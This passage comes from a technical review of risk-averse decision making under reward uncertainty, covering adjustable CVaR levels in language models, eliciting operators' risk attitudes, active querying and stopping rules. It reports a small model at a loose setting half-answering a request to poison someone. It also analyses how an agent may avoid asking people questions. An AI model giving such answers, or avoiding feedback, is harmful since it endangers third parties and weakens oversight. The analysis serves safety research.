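The bound is least reassuring for cautious operators, because CVaR changes fastest when q is small. For a fixed normal distribution, it changes at a rate of 1.6 standard deviations per unit of q at q = 0.5, 4.7 at q = 0.1 and 34 at q = 0.01. Evenly spaced training values that are only just close enough together in the middle of the range are therefore too far apart at low q. The bound also doesn't cover values below 0.1, the smallest used in training, although Liu and colleagues note that studies of energy systems often use values between 0.01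 and 0.1. Training at q = 0.01 would need far more than 32 responses per prompt, because a 1% tail would contain fewer than one of the 32 on average.

### What the setting achieved in tests

Liu and colleagues tested the model at four values of q left out of training. The table gives results for Pythia-70M, a very small language model, on two tasks, avoiding harmful responses and writing positive movie reviews. Each figure is the average score of the worst fraction q of responses, and higher is better.

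| Task | Policy | q = 0.2 | q = 0.4 | q = 0.6 | q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | One model with q as input | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |
| | Separate model for each q | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
| | One model trained only at q = 0.1 | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| Movie reviews | One model with q as input | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| | Separate model for each q | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
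| | One model trained only at q = 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

The adjustable model did almost as well as the separate models. The result was similar for Llama-3.1-8B on the harm task, where the two approaches were within 0.05 of each other. When another language model judged the small models' responses for safety, it preferred the separate models in 52 to 56% of comparisons on the harm task. Stating q in the prompt of an untrained Pythia-70M gave scores between 0.98 and 1.63, so the control has to be trained.

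The third row for each task shows whether an operator gains anything by adjusting q. On the harm task, a model trained only at q = 0.1 did nearly as well at every level. When Liu and colleagues relaxed the setting by raising the input from 0.16 to 0.46, the average score of the worst 20% of responses fell from 8.55 to 6.12. An operator who relaxed q on this task would therefore lose protection for almost no gain.

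There is more reason to adjust the setting on the movie review task, where the strict model scored 0.79 at q = 0.8 and the adjustable model scored 0.90. The scores varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.2, but a similar gap appeared with a larger Pythia model. The harm task measures only harm, so it can't show the gains in helpfulness that would justify a relaxed setting. Liu and colleagues report no human evaluation.

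### From varying responses to uncertain rewards

The tail in these experiments consists of sampled responses scored by one reward model, so q controls outcome risk. If a model always gives the same response to a prompt, its CVaR equals that response's score at every q, even if the response is harmful under half of the reward hypotheses.

To control reward risk, the designer would have to change the training round:

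1. Draw one q for the whole batch of prompts, and one λ if the criterion includes the mean.
2. Generate responses and score each of them under every reward hypothesis.
3. For each hypothesis, average the scores over all responses and prompts.
4. Find the threshold σ among these averages, and weight the hypotheses as PG-BROIL does.

The threshold would then depend on q and λ but not on the prompt, because the true hypothesis is the same for all prompts. A separate tail for each prompt would be too pessimistic, like Xu and Mannor's uncertainty set, in which every state can be bad at once. Eight prompts per batch would probably be too few for this version, since the averages have to be accurate enough to rank the hypotheses. The gating network could stay as it is. Liu and colleagues did not test such a model, and PG-BROIL trains a separate policy for each λ.

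### Working out the level from people's choices

An operator who finds q and λ hard to interpret may still find it easy to choose between concrete options. *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal, 2023) proposes a way to infer risk attitudes from such choices. The method starts with a finite list of candidates, each pairing a cost function with a risk measure. The mixture of mean and CVaR is one of the permitted measures, so a candidate can specify q and λ. In each round, the questioner designs a decision problem, the person chooses, and the questioner gives more weight to the candidates under which that choice was good.

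The questions have to vary, because operators with different attitudes to risk can make the same choice. An operator Ann, with q = 0.10 and λ = 0.90, and an operator Ben, with q = 0.05 and λ = 0.9455, both value the robot's crossing of the grey ground at −22.5, so they will agree on whether to take any given detour around it. But on ground with a 10% chance of −300 and a 90% chance of +30, Ann values the crossing at −32.7 and Ben at −19.2. If the detour is valued at −25, Ann will take it and Ben will cross.

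Cheng and colleagues prove that randomly designed questions eventually identify the right candidate if it is on the list. In simulations, questions designed to tell the candidates apart identified it much faster. Cheng and colleagues suggest using the method for automated investment advice, where risk questionnaires are already common. Operators could also compare whole policies, as in *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (2023), which looks for simpler ways to represent policies for people to compare.

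People also reveal their attitudes to risk when they act. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) extends earlier work by Majumdar and colleagues on inferring these attitudes from demonstrations. It assumes that a person considers a set of probability distributions over what might happen and minimizes the expected cost under the worst one. A larger set can represent a more cautious person. The method infers the set and the person's costs together.

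Ten people in a driving simulation had to follow another car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds the car ahead carried on, sped up or slowed down, each with probability 0.3, or changed lanes with probability 0.1. Singh and colleagues fitted their model to one minute of each person's driving and tested it on another minute. It predicted all ten drivers' following distances better than a risk-neutral model did, by 2.6 to 22.0% and by 10.6% on average.

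The largest gain was for a driver who stayed about six car lengths back, roughly twice as far as one the method classed as risk-neutral. According to the fitted model, the cautious driver acted as if the car ahead had a probability between 0.5 and 0.85 of slowing down. But Singh and colleagues had not told the drivers the true probabilities, so this driver may have misjudged the danger rather than been unusually averse to it.

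This result can't be converted exactly into a risk level. A mixture of mean and CVaR corresponds to a set of probabilities that always includes the original ones, but the range inferred for this driver excludes the true value of 0.3. No combination of q and λ can therefore reproduce that range.

Brown and colleagues chose not to copy the demonstrator's attitude to risk. Methods that copy it assume the demonstrator is suitably cautious, whereas BROIL is meant to find policies that may be safer than the demonstrations. Those methods also address randomness in the environment, and Brown and colleagues see no obvious way to adapt them to uncertainty about the reward.

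Demonstrations may not show how careful a person wants an agent to be when it is uncertain about the reward function, because a person who knows what they want doesn't face that uncertainty. Answers about ordinary gambles may not show this either, since people can treat unknown probabilities differently from known ones. Singh and colleagues describe a well-known experiment in which people prefer to bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls over an urn with an unknown mix, whichever color wins. Questions used to set the risk level should therefore describe an agent that is unsure what its operator wants.

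### Limits on the operator's authority

The main practical worry is that operators will set the level badly. A tail fraction is abstract, and the driving study suggests that people can act on probabilities far from the true ones. None of the experiments by Liu, Swazinna, Cheng or Singh and their colleagues tested whether people who set a risk level got a result that suited them. Liu and colleagues leave the choice of q open and know of no generally accepted procedure for it in any field. In practice, people follow regulations or try several values. Liu and colleagues mention a possible way forward in work by Gagne and Dayan, which estimates q from people's sequences of choices.

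A designer can reduce the difficulty by showing the operator what the robot will do at a given setting. For example, with q = 0.10 and λ = 0.5, the robot will accept a detour costing up to 132.5 to avoid the grey ground. An operator can judge whether that is sensible without understanding CVaR. This figure applies only to that stretch of ground, so the operator needs to see several examples before trusting a setting in new places.

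Understanding the setting doesn't help if the operator has the wrong incentives. Suppose the hypothesis worth −500 is that crossing ruins a neighbor's land but doesn't harm the operator. The operator's expected gain from crossing is then 30 instead of 5. An operator who ignores the neighbor can set λ close to 1, and the robot will cross.

Language models raise the same problem. Liu and colleagues give examples of how their model's responses change with q. In one, a user asks how to make poison to kill a boss. At q = 0.2, the model refused and advised against it. At q = 0.8, it still called the idea illegal and dangerous, but added that any attempt should take place under the supervision of a licensed professional. These are single responses from a small model, but the person at risk from a looser setting is the boss, who did not choose it.

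Liu and colleagues recommend that developers limit the range of q through safety policies, access controls and monitoring. For high-stakes uses such as medicine and law, they advise restricting users to a range the developer has validated, logging the levels users choose, and keeping separate safety filters and human oversight.

A limit on the setting doesn't limit the harm directly. Suppose the designer caps λ at 0.7, with q = 0.10. When the detour carries no penalty, the robot takes it at every permitted setting. When the detour carries a penalty of 100, the robot crosses at any λ above 0.62, and the neighbor again faces a 5% chance of ruined land. A floor on CVaR would limit the harm more directly. A floor of −150 rules out the crossing, which has a CVaR of −270, but still allows the detour. Like a target, a floor needs a meaningful reward scale, and the designer has to decide what the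 agent should do when no policy can meet it.

In Brown and colleagues' grid world, the agent took the shortcut through red at the strictest setting. It may therefore be unsafe to let anyone make the agent more cautious and require permission only to make it less cautious. The designer has to test the cautious end of the permitted range as carefully as the other end.

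## How a fixed level becomes less cautious as feedback accumulates

Even if the operator never changes q or λ, the agent will usually become less cautious as people give it more feedback. At a fixed q, the margin between the mean and the tail below it depends on how spread out the reward posterior is. Feedback narrows the posterior, so the margin shrinks. How much it shrinks depends on what the feedback is about, and for some parts of the reward it may not shrink at all.

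### A worked example

For normally distributed returns, CVaR is m − c(q)·s, where m is the mean, s is the standard deviation, and c(q) is φ(z)/q from the earlier conversion formula. Since c(q) depends only on the tail fraction q, the data affect CVaR only through m and s.

Suppose an agent can choose between an action of unknown value and a safe option worth 0. The action's true value is 0.5. Each human judgment of that value has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 2. With a flat prior, the posterior after n judgments has a mean equal to the average judgment and a standard deviation of 2/√n. If the average judgment is exactly 0.5, an agent that maximizes CVaR prefers the action once 0.5 exceeds c(q)·2/√n, which means n > 16·c(q)². For the percentile criterion, z replaces c(q).

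| Tail fraction q | c(q) | Judgments needed under CVaR | Judgments needed under the percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.40 | 32 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 50 | 27 |
| 0.05 | 2.06 | 69 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 114 | 87 |

In this example, q determines how long the agent waits, but not whether it eventually takes the action. Cutting q from 0.2 to 0.01 makes the wait about three and a half times as long. The size of the benefit matters more. If the action were worth 0.1 instead of 0.5, an agent with q = 0.05 would need 1,702 judgments instead of 69. Giving some weight to the mean shortens the wait, because doing so multiplies the margin by 1 − λ. With q = 0.05 and λ = 0.5, the agent needs only 18 judgments.

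These numbers are only typical, because real averages fluctuate. After 69 judgments, the average is below 0.5 half the time, and an agent with q = 0.05 needs 220 judgments to have a 95% chance of preferring the action. The opposite error is rarer. If the action were really worth 0, an agent with q = 0.05 would prefer it to the safe option about 2% of the time for every n, because the margin and the error in the average shrink together. But an agent that checks again after every judgment has many chances to make this mistake.

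### How general the rate is

Wu, Zhu and Zhou (2016), in *A Bayesian Risk Approach to Data-driven Stochastic Optimization*, derived the same pattern for a wide class of decisions that depend on an unknown parameter. They minimize costs. For returns, their results for large n are approximately:

- percentile = posterior mean − z·u/√n
- CVaR = posterior mean − c(q)·u/√n
- mean minus k times the variance = posterior mean − k·u²/n

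Here u depends on how sensitive the return is to the parameter and on how much one observation reveals about the parameter. In the worked example, u is 2. The results require the return to vary smoothly with the parameter and the posterior to approach a normal distribution around the parameter's true value. *On the Statistical Consistency of Risk-Sensitive Bayesian Decision-Making* (2019) notes that the analysis also assumes the risk measures can be computed.

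Wu and colleagues warn that the margin can outweigh everything else when data are scarce. With about 20 observations and q = 0.01, the decision maker may in effect be choosing the least uncertain option, whatever its expected value. In the worked example, the margin at that point is 1.19, more than twice the action's value. Wu and colleagues leave open how to choose q or k.

The third formula matters for developers who subtract a multiple of the variance from a reward ensemble's scores. That penalty shrinks as 1/n, faster than a CVaR margin does. The table continues the worked example, with k = 4.13 so that the two rules give the same margin after 16 judgments. The last column gives the tail fraction at which the CVaR margin would equal the variance penalty.

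| Judgments n | CVaR margin at q = 0.05 | Variance penalty | Equivalent q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 0.05 |
| 64 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| 256 | 0.26 | 0.064 | 0.69 |
| 1,024 | 0.13 | 0.016 | 0.86 |

With the variance penalty, the agent takes the action after 34 judgments instead of 69. A developer who tunes k on a small dataset and keeps it for a much larger one will therefore get a nearly risk-neutral agent, perhaps unintentionally.

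Caution can fade even faster when the posterior contains only a few clearly different hypotheses. In the earlier example of the robot at the grey ground, suppose the detour reduces reward by 10 and each piece of feedback is twice as likely if crossing is harmless as it is under either harmful hypothesis. Each piece then roughly halves the probability of harm. Under pure CVaR, the robot starts to cross after five pieces at q = 0.10 and after nine at q = 0.01, so making the tail fraction ten times smaller delays crossing by only four pieces of feedback.

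The 1/√n rate also holds for agents that know the reward but are uncertain about the dynamics. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* proves this for an agent that reapplies CVaR at every step. The margins add up over a run, but the total still shrinks like 1/√N, where N is the number of observed transitions. If the margin on the next state's value is the same everywhere, the total is γ/(1 − γ) times that margin, where γ is the discount factor. This is 4 times the margin for γ = 0.8 and 99 times for γ = 0.99. With datasets of 10,000 to a million transitions from a simulated game of crossing a frozen lake, the errors approached the distribution that the theorem predicts.

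The theorem assumes that every state keeps supplying a fixed share of the data. The smaller a state's share, the larger the margin. For example, a state that supplies 1% of the observations contributes ten times as much to the margin as it would if it supplied all of them. If a state's share is zero, the theorem no longer applies, and the margin need not shrink.

### Features that the feedback never touches

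Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyzed this problem for human comparisons. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and estimate the weights from the comparisons. Around the estimate they draw a region that contains the true weights with probability at least 1 − δ. Their cautious agent scores each policy by its lowest return over this region, which works out as

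score = h·θ̂ − f·√(hᵀ(Σ + κI)⁻¹h)

where

- h is the policy's average feature vector, measured from a reference point;
- θ̂ is the vector of estimated weights;
- Σ is a matrix that records how much, and in which directions, the compared options differed;
- f is the size of the region;
- κ is a small constant that keeps the formula defined where Σ is zero (the paper calls it λ, but it is not the mean weight).

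With the κ that Zhu and colleagues recommend, f shrinks like 1/√n and κ like 1/n. If the compared options often differed in some feature, that feature's entry in Σ stays roughly constant, so the penalty shrinks with f. If they never differed in it, Σ contributes nothing, and the penalty per unit of the feature is f/√κ. This penalty stays the same as comparisons accumulate, because f and √κ shrink at the same rate.

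The persistent penalty is useful. Zhu and colleagues construct a four-action problem in which an agent that trusts the estimated weights loses at least 0.1 on average, no matter how many comparisons it has, while the cautious agent's loss shrinks like 1/√n. Their theory is less helpful for setting the margin, because f contains an unspecified constant and grows exponentially with the largest reward the designer allows for.

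A Bayesian agent has the same difficulty. Suppose that in deployment the action in the worked example also involves a second feature, which was absent whenever people judged the action. The prior for this feature's contribution has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and the judgments don't narrow it. The posterior standard deviation of the action's value is then √(4/n + 0.09), which never falls below 0.3. At q = 0.2, the agent takes the action after 107 judgments instead of 32. At q = 0.1 or below, it never takes the action, because the margin stays above 0.5, whereas without the second feature a lower q would only delay the action.

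Javed and colleagues' robot arm, for example, would have stayed about as wary of the region its demonstrations never entered, even after thousands more comparisons of the same kind.

However, some untouched features are harmless. Zhu and colleagues give the example of two actions with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them reveals nothing about the weight of the first feature. If the agent scores each action separately, the penalty can grow without limit as κ shrinks. If it scores the first action relative to the second, the shared feature cancels and the penalty stays bounded. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the feature vector that appears most often in the data as the reference point. Shared features also cancel when a designer measures return relative to the demonstrator. An untouched feature therefore keeps the agent cautious only if the policies it is choosing between differ in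 that feature.

An agent that learns only from its own actions can also prevent itself from getting feedback on a feature by avoiding it. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* includes an experiment in which agents repeatedly chose among ten options with uncertain rewards and saw a noisy reward for each choice. The most cautious of the three CVaR agents, with q = 0.1, had the lowest total regret up to about 50,000 rounds. After 200,000 rounds it had the highest, above even that of an agent that ignored risk. The paper attributes this to the cautious agent's preference for options it already knew to be safe. Caution helped while data were scarce, but it also slowed the collection of data that would have made the agent less cautious.

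### A percentile bound on regret

If more feedback of the same kind won't help, the agent has to ask about something else. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking for a comparison between the two options whose difference in features is least covered by earlier comparisons. This reduces uncertainty about the weights, but some of that uncertainty may not affect what the agent should do. A more direct approach is to ask about situations where the agent's current policy might fall short of the best one. This requires estimating the policy's regret, which is the best possible return minus the policy's own, both under the true reward function.

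Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to bound this regret without knowing the true reward:

1. Draw reward hypotheses from the posterior given the demonstrations.
2. For each hypothesis, find the best policy and subtract the return of the policy under test. This gives one possible value of the regret.
3. Sort these values and read off the percentile at 1 − q, moving a few places up the list to allow for the finite number of samples.

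Brown and Niekum tested the bound using optimal demonstrations in 200 random grid worlds with eight types of terrain. The table shows how far each bound exceeded the true regret on average, and how often it was at least as high as the true regret. The last row is an older bound by Syed and Schapire, which doesn't account for how likely each reward function is.

| Bound | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations | Bound held |
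|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile, q = 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
| Percentile, q = 0.01 | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Syed and Schapire | 142.6 | 63.8 | 47.5 | 100% |

In these worlds, no policy can have a regret above 10, so the older bound is uninformative even after nine demonstrations. It would take 23,146 demonstrations for it to match the percentile bound after one. Between one demonstration and nine, the older bound falls by a factor of three, in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The percentile bounds fall by a factor of about seven, probably because successive demonstrations started from different places and so covered new parts of the world.

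A bound of this kind can also rank policies produced by other methods. Brown and Niekum used a single demonstration of collision-free driving in a simulator to assess three policies. At q = 0.05, the regret bound was 0.85 for a policy that avoided other cars, 1.09 for one that ignored them and 2.44 for one that tried to hit them. A simpler worst-case bound, based on how often each feature occurred, ranked the policy that avoided cars as the worst. This was because that policy preferred the right lane while the demonstrator had used all three, and lane positions occur far more often than collisions.

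The percentile bound is only as reliable as the posterior it is computed from. When 20% of the demonstrator's actions were random but the model assumed almost none were, the bound was often too low.

### Choosing the next question

*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) uses this bound to choose questions. Its method, ActiveVaR, computes the percentile of regret separately for each possible starting state. It then asks for a demonstration in the state where this percentile is highest, updates the posterior and repeats. In a variant, the robot performs a run from that state and the person marks which parts were good or bad. The policy under test is the best one for the most probable reward function, so the robot is cautious in choosing what to ask but not in how it acts.

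A small grid world with four colors of terrain shows why regret is a better guide to choosing questions than uncertainty alone. After one demonstration, ActiveVaR and an older method, which asks where the best action is most uncertain, both chose a state next to a blue cell. For the second question, ActiveVaR asked about yellow, while the older method chose another state next to blue. Every route from that side of the grid crosses blue, so knowing blue's exact penalty would not change the robot's path.

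Brown and colleagues then compared the methods in grids of 64 cells with 48 features. ActiveVaR reduced the loss faster than the older method when the robot asked for single actions. When the robot asked for critiques, ARC, a method that looks for the most informative question, learned more from each one. But ARC took 866 seconds to choose a question and ActiveVaR took 0.01 seconds, a difference that matters a lot when a person is waiting.

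Carefully chosen questions were only slightly better than random ones in these grids, where almost any state was informative. But in a grid with sparse rewards and a barrier, random questioning took on average 3.45 times more demonstrations to bring the worst-case loss below 0.01. Choosing questions carefully matters most when few situations are informative, such as when the robot needs to learn about a feature that ordinary feedback rarely covers.

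The same approach worked for a robot learning to set a table by placing a vase in the center, away from other objects, or a spoon in a bowl. The robot generated 50 random arrangements and asked about the one with the highest percentile of placement error. Placement error is the distance between the position the robot chose and the best position under each reward hypothesis. Over 100 trials with simulated demonstrations, these questions led to smaller errors than random ones. The bound stayed above the actual worst error and tightened as demonstrations arrived. Because risk is measured as a distance on the table, an operator can easily say how much is acceptable.

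### Knowing when to stop asking

ActiveVaR stops once the highest percentile falls below a threshold. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024) studied such a stopping rule in detail in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The robot declares that it has enough demonstrations when its regret is at most ε with posterior probability of at least 1 − q. The operator now chooses two numbers, the tail fraction q and the acceptable regret ε.

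Like a target, ε needs a meaningful scale. Brown and colleagues had suggested dividing the regret by the best possible return, but adding a constant to every reward changes that ratio. Trinh and colleagues divide it by the gap between the best policy and one that acts at random:

normalized regret = (best return − robot's return) / (best return − random policy's return)

A value of 0 means the robot's policy is optimal, and a value of 1 means it is no better than acting at random. Adding a constant to every return or rescaling all of them doesn't change the ratio.

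The rule was tested with q = 0.05 and thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5 in two tasks with discrete states (a grid world and driving) and two with continuous states (landing a spacecraft and steering around lava). One competing rule stopped when the robot's policy had not changed for several demonstrations. The other set some demonstrations aside and stopped when the policy matched all of those.

In the discrete tasks, the regret rule was almost always right about whether the robot's regret was below the threshold, and it needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the rule that used held-out demonstrations. The unchanged-policy rule needed slightly fewer demonstrations than the regret rule in these tasks but was much less accurate. A policy may stop changing because the latest demonstrations add no new information. In the continuous tasks, the regret rule needed fewer demonstrations than either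 of the other rules.

Letting the robot choose where to ask for demonstrations, as in ActiveVaR, reduced the share of states that needed one by about 13%, with no loss of accuracy. Trinh and colleagues tested this only in the discrete tasks. The reduction is modest compared with the barrier example, perhaps because randomly chosen states were already fairly informative.

They also ran a study with 11 people recruited on a university campus. Each person taught a simulated robot in the grid world and in the driving task under all three rules, without knowing which rule was in use. The threshold was 0.3. Participants taught from a given reward function in the grid world and wrote their own for the driving task. Afterwards they rated from 1 to 5 how well the robot's policy matched what they wanted.

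| Stopping rule | Grid world: states demonstrated | Grid world: rating | Driving: states demonstrated | Driving: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret bound | 22% | 4.31 | 25% | 4.15 |
| Unchanged policy | 45% | 3.47 | 69% | 3.00 |
| Held-out demonstrations | 64% | 4.00 | 60% | 4.00 |

The reduction in demonstrations was statistically significant in both tasks, but the differences in ratings were not, and with 11 participants the study could have detected only large ones. The study therefore supports the claim that the regret rule saves effort without an obvious loss of quality, but not that people prefer the results. The participants also needed over 60% fewer demonstrations than the simulated teachers had at the same threshold, even though 14% of the participants' demonstrations in the grid world and 8% in the driving task were suboptimal. Trinh and colleagues think this is because people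 chose informative demonstrations, whereas the simulated ones came from random states.

Repetitive demonstrations don't satisfy the rule. When Trinh and colleagues supplied only redundant or ambiguous ones, the robot kept asking for more. It should do so when the demonstrations haven't covered a feature that affects its choices, but a person who keeps demonstrating the same thing could go on forever. The rule therefore works best when the robot also indicates where it needs help. If the robot's model of the reward leaves out such a feature, the robot will stop too early.

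The rule also has the usual weakness of a percentile, which is that it ignores how bad the outcomes beyond it are. If the robot at the grey ground plans to cross, its regret is 0 with probability 0.9. At q = 0.10 it would therefore meet any threshold and stop asking, despite a 5% chance of disaster. A bound based on CVaR would keep it asking. Brown and Niekum note that CVaR could replace the percentile in their method, which seems safer when harms are rare but severe.

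## Changing the level itself over time

At a fixed q and λ, feedback already makes most agents less cautious, so a designer who also loosens the level relaxes the agent twice. The level may still have to move if the stakes change, for example when a robot leaves a test site for a busy street, and the operator then picks a new setting. Designers also change q or λ for three other reasons that are easy to confuse:

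- New information changes the level that an existing plan implies, in either direction.
- Repeated decisions can require a stricter level, if one guarantee has to cover all of them.
- Optimization is often easier at a loose level, so some training methods start there and tighten. The finished agent is still meant to have the original target level.

### How an answer can reverse a plan

Suppose an agent with λ = 0.2 and q = 0.5 is about to ask a person a question. It will hear A or B with equal probability and then choose a safe or a bold action. Three reward hypotheses fit the evidence so far:

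| Probability | Answer if true | Return of safe | Return of bold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | B | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | A | 10 | 30 |
| 0.25 | A | 10 | 5 |

Before the answer, both actions have a CVaR of 0, because the worst half of the posterior is the hypothesis that goes with B. Bold has a mean of 8.75 and safe has a mean of 5. Bold therefore scores 1.75 and safe scores 1, so the agent plans to be bold if it hears A.

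When A arrives, the agent solves the problem again with the same λ and q. The worst half of the remaining posterior is the hypothesis under which bold returns 5. Bold scores 0.2 × 17.5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7.5, while safe scores 10. The agent drops its plan even though A was one of the two answers it had planned for, a problem known as time inconsistency.

An agent that foresees the reversal has a reason to avoid asking the question. Before asking, it values the bold action at 1.75 and the safe action, which it would end up choosing if it asked, at 1. It would therefore give up as much as 0.75 of return to avoid hearing the answer. An agent that maximizes expected return never has this incentive, because it can always ignore free information.

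### The level that the original plan implies

The mixture of mean and CVaR equals a plan's expected value under the worst allowed reweighting of the posterior. With these settings, a reweighting can multiply each hypothesis's probability by between 0.2 and 1.8. For the bold plan, the worst reweighting multiplies the probability of the B hypothesis by 1.8 and that of each A hypothesis by 0.2, giving probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05.

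The two A hypotheses have the same multiplier, so they remain equally likely relative to each other. An agent that keeps to its original plan should therefore be risk-neutral after hearing A. It should compare the actions by their plain averages, 17.5 and 10, and be bold.

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, use a general rule of this kind for pure CVaR, based on a theorem by Pflug and Pichler. If ξ is the factor by which the worst case multiplies the probability of an event, the level after that event is

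new q = q·ξ

The same reasoning extends to the mixture. After an answer whose probability is multiplied by ξ,

- new λ = λ/ξ
- new q = q·(ξ − λ)/(1 − λ)

For answer A, ξ = 0.2 and the new λ is 1. For answer B, ξ = 1.8, so the new λ is 0.11 and the new q is 1. CVaR at q = 1 is the mean, so the plan implies a risk-neutral level after B as well. Each answer leaves only hypotheses that were treated alike in the worst case, so the agent has nothing left to hedge against.

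The multipliers average to 1 across the possible answers, so under pure CVaR the implied levels average to the original q. Some answers raise the level and others lower it, so a designer who wants q to rise steadily as feedback arrives needs some other justification.

*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives an example with pure CVaR at q = 0.1. An agent gets 2 with probability 0.9, and otherwise reaches a state where it chooses between a sure 0 and a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. Evaluated from the start, planning to gamble has a CVaR of 0.7 and planning to take the sure 0 has a CVaR of 0, so the agent plans to gamble. Once it is in that state, the gamble's CVaR at the same level is −2, so it takes the sure 0 instead. The state makes up the agent's entire original tail, so ξ = 10 and the implied level is 0.1 × 10 = 1.0. CVaR at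 level 1.0 is the mean, which is 0.7 for the gamble, so an agent using the implied level would still gamble.

Human feedback adds a further complication because people's answers are noisy, so the same reward hypothesis can remain possible after either answer, A or B. The hypothesis's expected return then averages over both answers, so a criterion for reward risk applies the same multiplier to it after either one. Chow and colleagues' rule allows a different multiplier after each answer, so it also guards against outcome risk, in this case the risk of an unlucky answer.

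An agent that wants to hedge only against reward risk can save the reweighted probabilities from its original plan, update them by Bayes' rule as answers arrive, and maximize expected return under the updated probabilities. If policies may be randomized, the original plan is always among the best policies by this measure. The agent still has to store the plan itself, because other policies may tie with it.

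### Why the current level is not enough information

Chow and colleagues wanted to track the level of a given policy and also to find the best policy. Their algorithm computes an action for every combination of state and current level, and they believed it solved the problem for all starting levels at once. Hau and colleagues (2023) found small problems for which the algorithm returns a suboptimal policy.

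Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions in Markov Decision Processes*, explain the failure using one of these problems. The agent starts at level q = 0.5 and moves to one of two equally likely states, one of which has three actions. In that state, the algorithm's policy takes action 2 if the current level is at most 0.5 and action 1 otherwise. According to the algorithm, the worst case leaves the probabilities of the two states unchanged, so the level stays at 0.5 and the agent takes action 2.

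But the worst case for action 2 puts all the probability on that state. That would raise the implied level to 1, where the policy prescribes action 1. The algorithm therefore never considers action 2 with that worst case, so it overestimates the policy's CVaR. Godbout and Durand prove that the computed value can be too high but never too low. The value is accurate for policies that ignore the current level, so the rule can safely describe a plan the agent has already chosen, like the bold plan above.

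Godbout and Durand also show that a better algorithm can't fully solve the problem. In the same example, the best plans for starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all imply a level of 0.5 in the state with three actions, but they require actions 2, 3 and 1 respectively. No rule based only on the state and the current level can be right for all three. They recommend training a separate policy for each starting level of interest. Their result doesn't rule out a model like Liu and colleagues', which takes the starting q as an input and keeps it fixed.

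A policy from the flawed algorithm can still be useful. Chow and colleagues tested theirs on a vehicle crossing a map with 80 obstacles, some of which had moved by one cell since the vehicle planned its route. The risk-neutral policy failed in more than 120 of 400 runs, while the policy with q = 0.11 failed in 5. The cost of that policy's successful routes was only about 4% higher.

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same rule to an agent whose beliefs change during the task. They describe an opponent with a fixed budget, which it can spend on making bad models of the world more likely or on making bad luck more likely within a model. Whatever the opponent spends at one step is unavailable later. In one test, the agent starts with 10 units of money and makes up to six bets without knowing its chance of winning:

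| Agent's q | Average of worst 3% | Average of worst 20% | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 9.98 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.00 | 20.09 | 46.84 |
| 1 (risk-neutral) | 0.00 | 17.07 | 59.36 |

The strictest agent hardly ever gambles, and the agent with q = 0.2 loses everything in its worst 3% of games. Godbout and Durand list this method among those built on Chow and colleagues' procedure, so the doubts about optimality apply to it too. The scores come from 2,000 simulated games and don't depend on the disputed theory. In both this experiment and Chow and colleagues', the agent knew its reward function but was uncertain about the outcomes of its actions.

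### Keeping the plan or solving again

Gagne and Dayan compare three ways of handling the level in a small grid. The agent gains 3 by leaving on the right and loses 2 by quitting on the left. Every move can slip downward, toward a lava pit that costs 15, and moves to the right slip twice as often. With q = 0.18, the three agents behave differently:

- The agent that keeps its original plan heads for the goal from every row, even the one next to the lava.
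- The agent that solves again at q = 0.18 in every state heads for the goal at first, but turns back to quit if it slips.
- The agent that applies CVaR to its own later CVaR scores, which is called nesting, quits immediately.

Nesting avoids reversals but can be extremely cautious. In another of Gagne and Dayan's examples, a nested agent with q = 0.1 accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid a loss of 5 that has a probability of only 0.001 at a point the agent is unlikely to reach. At each stage, the agent treats the worst tenth of the next stage's outcomes as certain, so a remote possibility can dominate the decision.

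The choice between keeping the plan and solving again is harder. Keeping the plan gives the best score as judged from the start, which is what an operator who accepted a guarantee then would want. But it can look reckless later. An agent that started next to the lava with q = 0.18 would quit, so an operator watching the first agent continue might reasonably want to stop it.

Solving again makes each decision defensible given what the agent knows at the time. This is attractive for reward risk, because a hypothesis that the evidence has ruled out was never true, and it seems odd for it to affect later choices. But solving again also gives the agent an incentive to avoid questions, so a designer who prefers this approach should not let the agent decide whether or when people give feedback.

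Data on human behavior don't show which of the three approaches people use. Gagne and Dayan fitted q to the choices of 792 people in a two-step task, and allowing for risk aversion improved the fit for 40% of them. But the task was so simple that all three approaches gave equivalent results.

### Guarantees over many decisions

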